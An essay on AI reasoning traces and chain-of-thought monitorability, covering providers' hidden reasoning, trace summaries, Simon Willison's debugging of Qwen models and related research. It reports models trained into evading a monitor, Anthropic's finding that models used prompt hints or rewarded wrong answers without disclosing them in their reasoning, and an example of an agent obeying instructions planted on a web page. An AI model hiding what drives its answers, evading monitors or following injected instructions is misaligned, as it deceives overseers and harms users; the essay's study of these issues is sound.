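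OpenAI's later paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on November 10, found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without a written chain of thought, as does lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction during initial training. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. They call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, published on December 5, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the link with perplexity and urged every leading laboratory to publish its own figures.

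These findings partly support Pachocki, since better text prediction is a very general kind of progress. They also suggest that architecture can contribute, as the critics argued. Whatever the cause, if Astra does more of its work without writing it down, developers who share Willison's complaint would learn less about an answer from its raw trace than from o1's, even if OpenAI released every token. Internal loops also don't produce tokens, so they wouldn't appear in the reasoning count on a bill. OpenAI may have withheld its models' reasoning during the years when developers could have learned the most from it.

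The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models they tried, each of which had become harder to monitor, one of them through training that taught it to evade a monitor. The paper leaves open how well the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. If they do survive, OpenAI's rule against training the chain of thought is too broad, because rewarding reasoning for being informative has a very different effect from rewarding it for looking acceptable.

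## What developers can see instead, and what it tells them

This example illustrates Willison's complaint but is not his own. Suppose a developer asks a model for the notice period in a long contract and gets a wrong answer. The model may have misread the instruction and looked up the payment deadline. It may have lacked a fact, perhaps because the developer forgot to include an amendment. Or it may have found the right clause and then dropped it for a worse one. The wrong answer could look the same in each case, but the developer would need to reword the prompt in the first, add a document in the second, and perhaps tell the model which clause takes priority in the third. Without seeing the reasoning, the developer has to try these fixes in turn and pay for new reasoning each time.

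OpenAI's API marks a response "incomplete" when the model runs out of tokens, so a developer can detect this without a trace. But a trace would show whether the task required that many tokens or the model wasted them.

### Debugging with Qwen's traces

Willison's notes on open-weight models show how much a trace can add. In August 2026 he tried Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that fits in a 17GB file and runs on a good laptop. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) reports that at the default reasoning effort, "xhigh", the model took 21 minutes and 22,276 reasoning tokens to produce a pelican drawing of 3,223 tokens. In earlier attempts, his software had limited the model to 8,192 tokens in total, and the model had used them all thinking about quite ordinary problems.

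He then asked for a drawing of a circle. Several minutes later the model produced an elaborate animation, which he called beautiful and "entirely not what I had asked for". The trace shows that the model understood the request, though someone who saw only the output might think it hadn't. The model first calls the task a "simple request" and repeats that the user wants a circle, but as it keeps reasoning it decides to add guide circles, tick marks and a slowly rotating ring. So the developer doesn't need to describe the circle more clearly. Willison's remedy was to start with low reasoning effort or none.

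That remedy can make the output worse. Willison also asked the model for a web page that draws labeled boxes on a photograph. The page put the boxes in the wrong place when reasoning was off and worked when it was on, but the working version included a demonstration scene of two pelicans that he hadn't requested. The trace contains the idea of adding a sample image, a note that the page can't depend on images from elsewhere, and a plan to draw pelican shapes at the coordinates in Willison's prompt, where the example label was "pelicans". A developer who wanted to remove the pelicans would know from the trace what to change first.

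Willison (2026) later gave the same model an arithmetic test that Colin Frasier had devised for GPT-4o. The model had to add two numbers of up to 13 digits each and write the answer in words. Without reasoning, it got 1,195 of 5,070 sums right, or just under 24%. With reasoning, it got 167 of 169. In the traces, the model lines up the digits, adds them from the right and carries, in one case after writing "Wait, let me redo this more carefully." A reader can check every column. For each of the two wrong answers, the trace would show whether the model missed a carry, and where, or added correctly and then wrote the wrong words. In the second case, the developer could have ordinary code turn the number into words.

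Some traces are much less helpful. In July 2025, Willison (2025) tried an earlier Qwen reasoning model whose trace seemed to go carefully through each part of the pelican and bicycle, including where to put it, but the parts of the finished drawing were nowhere near a sensible arrangement. A developer could conclude from the trace that the model probably hadn't misread the prompt, but would have little idea what to do next.

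### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

None of the three companies sends developers the raw reasoning trace from its commercial models. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe similar substitutes with different defaults.

| | What the API sends by default | What it adds on request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answer, reasoning token count | Summary, encrypted reasoning |
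| Anthropic (recent models) | Answer, encrypted reasoning | Summary |
| Google | Answer, encrypted reasoning, reasoning token count | Summary |

Developers can tell from a token count that a model overthought a simple request, as Qwen did with the circle, but not that it used the tokens on decorations.

A reasoning summary might show developers why an easy problem used so many tokens. In one of Google's samples, the model solves x² + 4x + 4 = 0 by factoring, then with the quadratic formula, then by completing the square, and then checks the answer by substituting it into the equation. Google advises developers to read the summaries to understand failures and improve their prompts. OpenAI's sample is less informative. The model names the capital of France in a six-word answer, and the summary, at about 70 words, describes how it considered adding a hint of Parisian charm but decided to be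 brief.

Summaries are not always available. OpenAI may require a customer to verify its organization first, and Google's API can return an empty summary if the model reasoned very little. Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a guide for business customers, says they can inspect the "full thinking process" in the web console, but later describes what the console shows as summarized steps.

Anthropic has moved closer to OpenAI's practice since Willison complained. In 2025 it presented Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model whose reasoning users could see. According to its current guide, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and a different model writes the summary that developers can see instead. On recent models, developers get the summary only if they ask for it. Leaving it out makes the answer appear sooner but doesn't reduce the bill.

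The same guide offers a little support for Willison's argument. With some older Claude models, the first few lines of the summary are more detailed, which Anthropic calls "particularly helpful for prompt engineering purposes". If a few lines of extra detail help developers improve their prompts, more would presumably help further.

Developers can't reliably recover hidden reasoning by asking a model to explain itself in its answer. Anthropic warns that several of its recent models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning there. An ordinary worked solution also leaves out much of what a developer wants when debugging. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorted the steps in reasoning traces and final answers by kind of thinking. Evaluation, such as checking a result or judging an approach, made up 18.8% of the steps in the traces but only 5.4%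 in the answers. If a model found the right clause in a contract and then rejected it, the answer would probably omit the rejection.

Summaries may have the same weakness. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that a summary can lose the original's hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. The researchers did not test this. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the hidden reasoning of several Claude models was about five times as long as the summaries. Much of what a summary cuts may be repetition, so the ratio alone doesn't show how much useful information is missing.

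In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Algaba and colleagues tested whether summaries and traces made it easier to predict if a model's answer was correct. How much they helped varied substantially with the reader's ability and with whether the reader could see the prompt.

Encrypted reasoning lets a model continue its earlier reasoning after using a tool. For example, a model might reason about a bug, have the developer's program run a test, and resume its reasoning when the result arrives. If the provider hasn't stored the earlier reasoning, the program has to send it back with the result. The provider therefore gives the program an encrypted copy to return. For some accounts, Anthropic's API also rejects the request if the developer has changed the messages that came before the encrypted block. The developer can save the encrypted reasoning but can't read it, so it doesn't help with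 debugging.

### Full traces from open-weight models

A developer who wants to read all of a model's reasoning can use an open-weight model. DeepSeek-R1 made this option famous in January 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suspected that R1 got so much attention partly because it showed users its chain of thought, whereas o1 showed "only the final answer". (ChatGPT users could in fact see summaries of o1's reasoning.) Amodei called showing the reasoning a user interface choice that had nothing to do with the model itself. Willison (2025) quoted the remark and said he enjoyed it. Amodei was guessing, but his remark suggests that programmers like Willison weren't the only people who wanted to see the reasoning.

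OpenAI has since released open-weight models called gpt-oss. In the OpenAI forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a developer wondered why the API documentation had a field for reasoning text when OpenAI didn't provide raw reasoning tokens, then learned that gpt-oss gives full access to them. OpenAI could hardly have hidden them, since anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can read all of its output.

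Open-weight models have drawbacks as a substitute. Qwen 3.8 27B produced 15 to 30 tokens a second on Willison's machines, while GPT-5.6 Sol produced 74 on OpenAI's servers. More importantly, Qwen's trace shows only what Qwen did. If GPT-5.5 gets a contract wrong, the developer can give the same contract to Qwen, but Qwen may get it right, or get it wrong for another reason.

### Willison's later position

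Willison was still unhappy about missing reasoning when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, though he had used the model for two weeks before the launch and called it his new favorite. In *GPT-5* (Willison, 2025), he writes that he had expected the lack of thinking traces in the API to be his "biggest disappointment" with the model, until he found an option that returns summaries. His heading for this, "Thinking traces in the API", is generous to OpenAI because the option returns only summaries. He also pointed out, as he hadn't in 2024, that without summaries a user may face a long wait with nothing on the screen.

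He then built the summaries into his own tool, LLM. On 12 May, he announced a test version in *llm 0.32a2* (Willison, 2026) that displayed OpenAI's summaries in a different color from the answer. The stable version followed on 4 August. *New release of LLM adds support for reasoning traces* (Willison, 2026) explains that LLM now shows the reasoning by default, but sends it to a separate output channel to keep it out of answers that other programs will use. Later that month, Willison (2026) updated a plugin so that LLM could also show traces from models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies.

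With GPT-5.6 the tool shows a summary of the reasoning, while with an open-weight model it can show the model's own text. It presents both in the same way, and Willison's release notes call both "reasoning traces". A user who doesn't know the difference could easily trust a summary too much.

Willison seems to have accepted summaries for practical reasons, not because he thought they were good enough. On 11 August 2026, he welcomed research that had recovered some raw traces from commercial models, and regretted that the companies had since blocked the method.

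### What a full trace would prove

In 2025 Anthropic ran an experiment that bears on whether a raw trace contains the "key details" Willison wanted to see. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer added to the prompt. One hint said a Stanford professor favored a particular option, and another hid the answer in invented data about the question. After confirming that the models had used the hints, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned them.

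Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. When the hint included a claim that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. In one example, Claude answered D without the hint, switched to C when the hint pointed to C, and did not mention the hint in its reasoning.

This can hide the cause of a bug from a developer. If a stray note in a document had led the model to a wrong answer, the trace would often give a plausible argument for that answer without mentioning the note. A long trace would not be a sign of completeness, since the traces that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it.

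Anthropic trained Claude on difficult math and coding tasks so that it would rely more on its written reasoning, but this did not fix the problem. The share of hints mentioned in that reasoning rose at first, then leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings their written reasoning disclosed it in under 2% of cases.

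These results concern one kind of omission, in artificial quizzes, by models from two companies, so they don't show that three quarters of what a trace contains is false. Anthropic also points out that the questions were not hard enough to force the models to reason in writing. In Willison's addition test, by contrast, Qwen usually failed without written working and almost always succeeded with it, so it very probably used the working to reach its answers. A developer has more reason to trust a trace when the model can't do the task without one.

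### Who can read a trace

Even a complete and honest reasoning trace is useful only to a reader who can spot its errors. Li and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to act as a jury and judge how well other models had analyzed code for security flaws. The jury saw the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and labeled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the smallest of the three models being judged, the jury agreed fully with the human labels 42% of the time. Labeling every analysis correct would have agreed 53% of the time. Across all three judged models, the jury labeled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

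One model's output included the false claim that null characters inside a piece of text would make a C program reserve too little memory for a copy. C marks the end of text with a null character, and the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same one, so the danger does not exist. The jury unanimously accepted the claim, while two human reviewers independently rejected it. This supports Willison's wish to read the reasoning himself, at least for subjects a developer knows well. However, the two reviewers agreed only moderately with each other across the whole set, so human readers can also be wrong.

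The length of raw traces is another obstacle. *ReTrace* (2025) reports a user study in which people either read raw traces or explored them through diagrams. Those who read the raw text wrote poorer summaries of the model's strategy, and their typical error in an estimation task was 14.6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for those who used diagrams. Several participants struggled to see how the steps fitted together. Software for viewing traces may therefore help, but developers could choose it themselves and still look up the original.

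Reasoning traces may also become less readable to people. In August 2026, Willison looked at the trace of Hy4, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Tencent, as it planned a drawing of a pelican. He noticed its "slightly truncated English", and supposed that perfect grammar was of no use in hidden reasoning and used extra tokens. The text is still easy to follow. It raises the option of a helmet, notes that this might hide the bird's head, and concludes probably not. It then rejects sunglasses and water in a few words each. The missing articles and verbs do little harm here, but shorthand would become a problem if ordinary words lost their usual meanings. Good grammar doesn't make a trace faithful either, and a fluent explanation that leaves out the decisive hint is more misleading than Hy4's notes.

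### Finding faults with an incomplete trace

Even an incomplete trace can give a developer something to try when fixing a prompt. If the trace gives the wrong date for a contract, the developer can check the contract, correct the prompt and run it again.

The fault is also sometimes explicit in the trace. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a model that follows instructions planted on a web page and writes in its reasoning, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A developer could learn from that sentence alone where the attack came from. But Anthropic's experiment shows that a trace with no mention of an outside influence is poor evidence that there was none.

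Willison's web page contained pelicans he hadn't requested, and he concluded from the trace that the model drew them purely because of the label in his prompt. But he also joked that models everywhere might now be inclined to draw pelicans after nearly two years of exposure to his own test. The trace can't settle which explanation is right, because a habit picked up in training might never appear in the reasoning. He could find out more by changing the label to "dogs" and running the prompt again.
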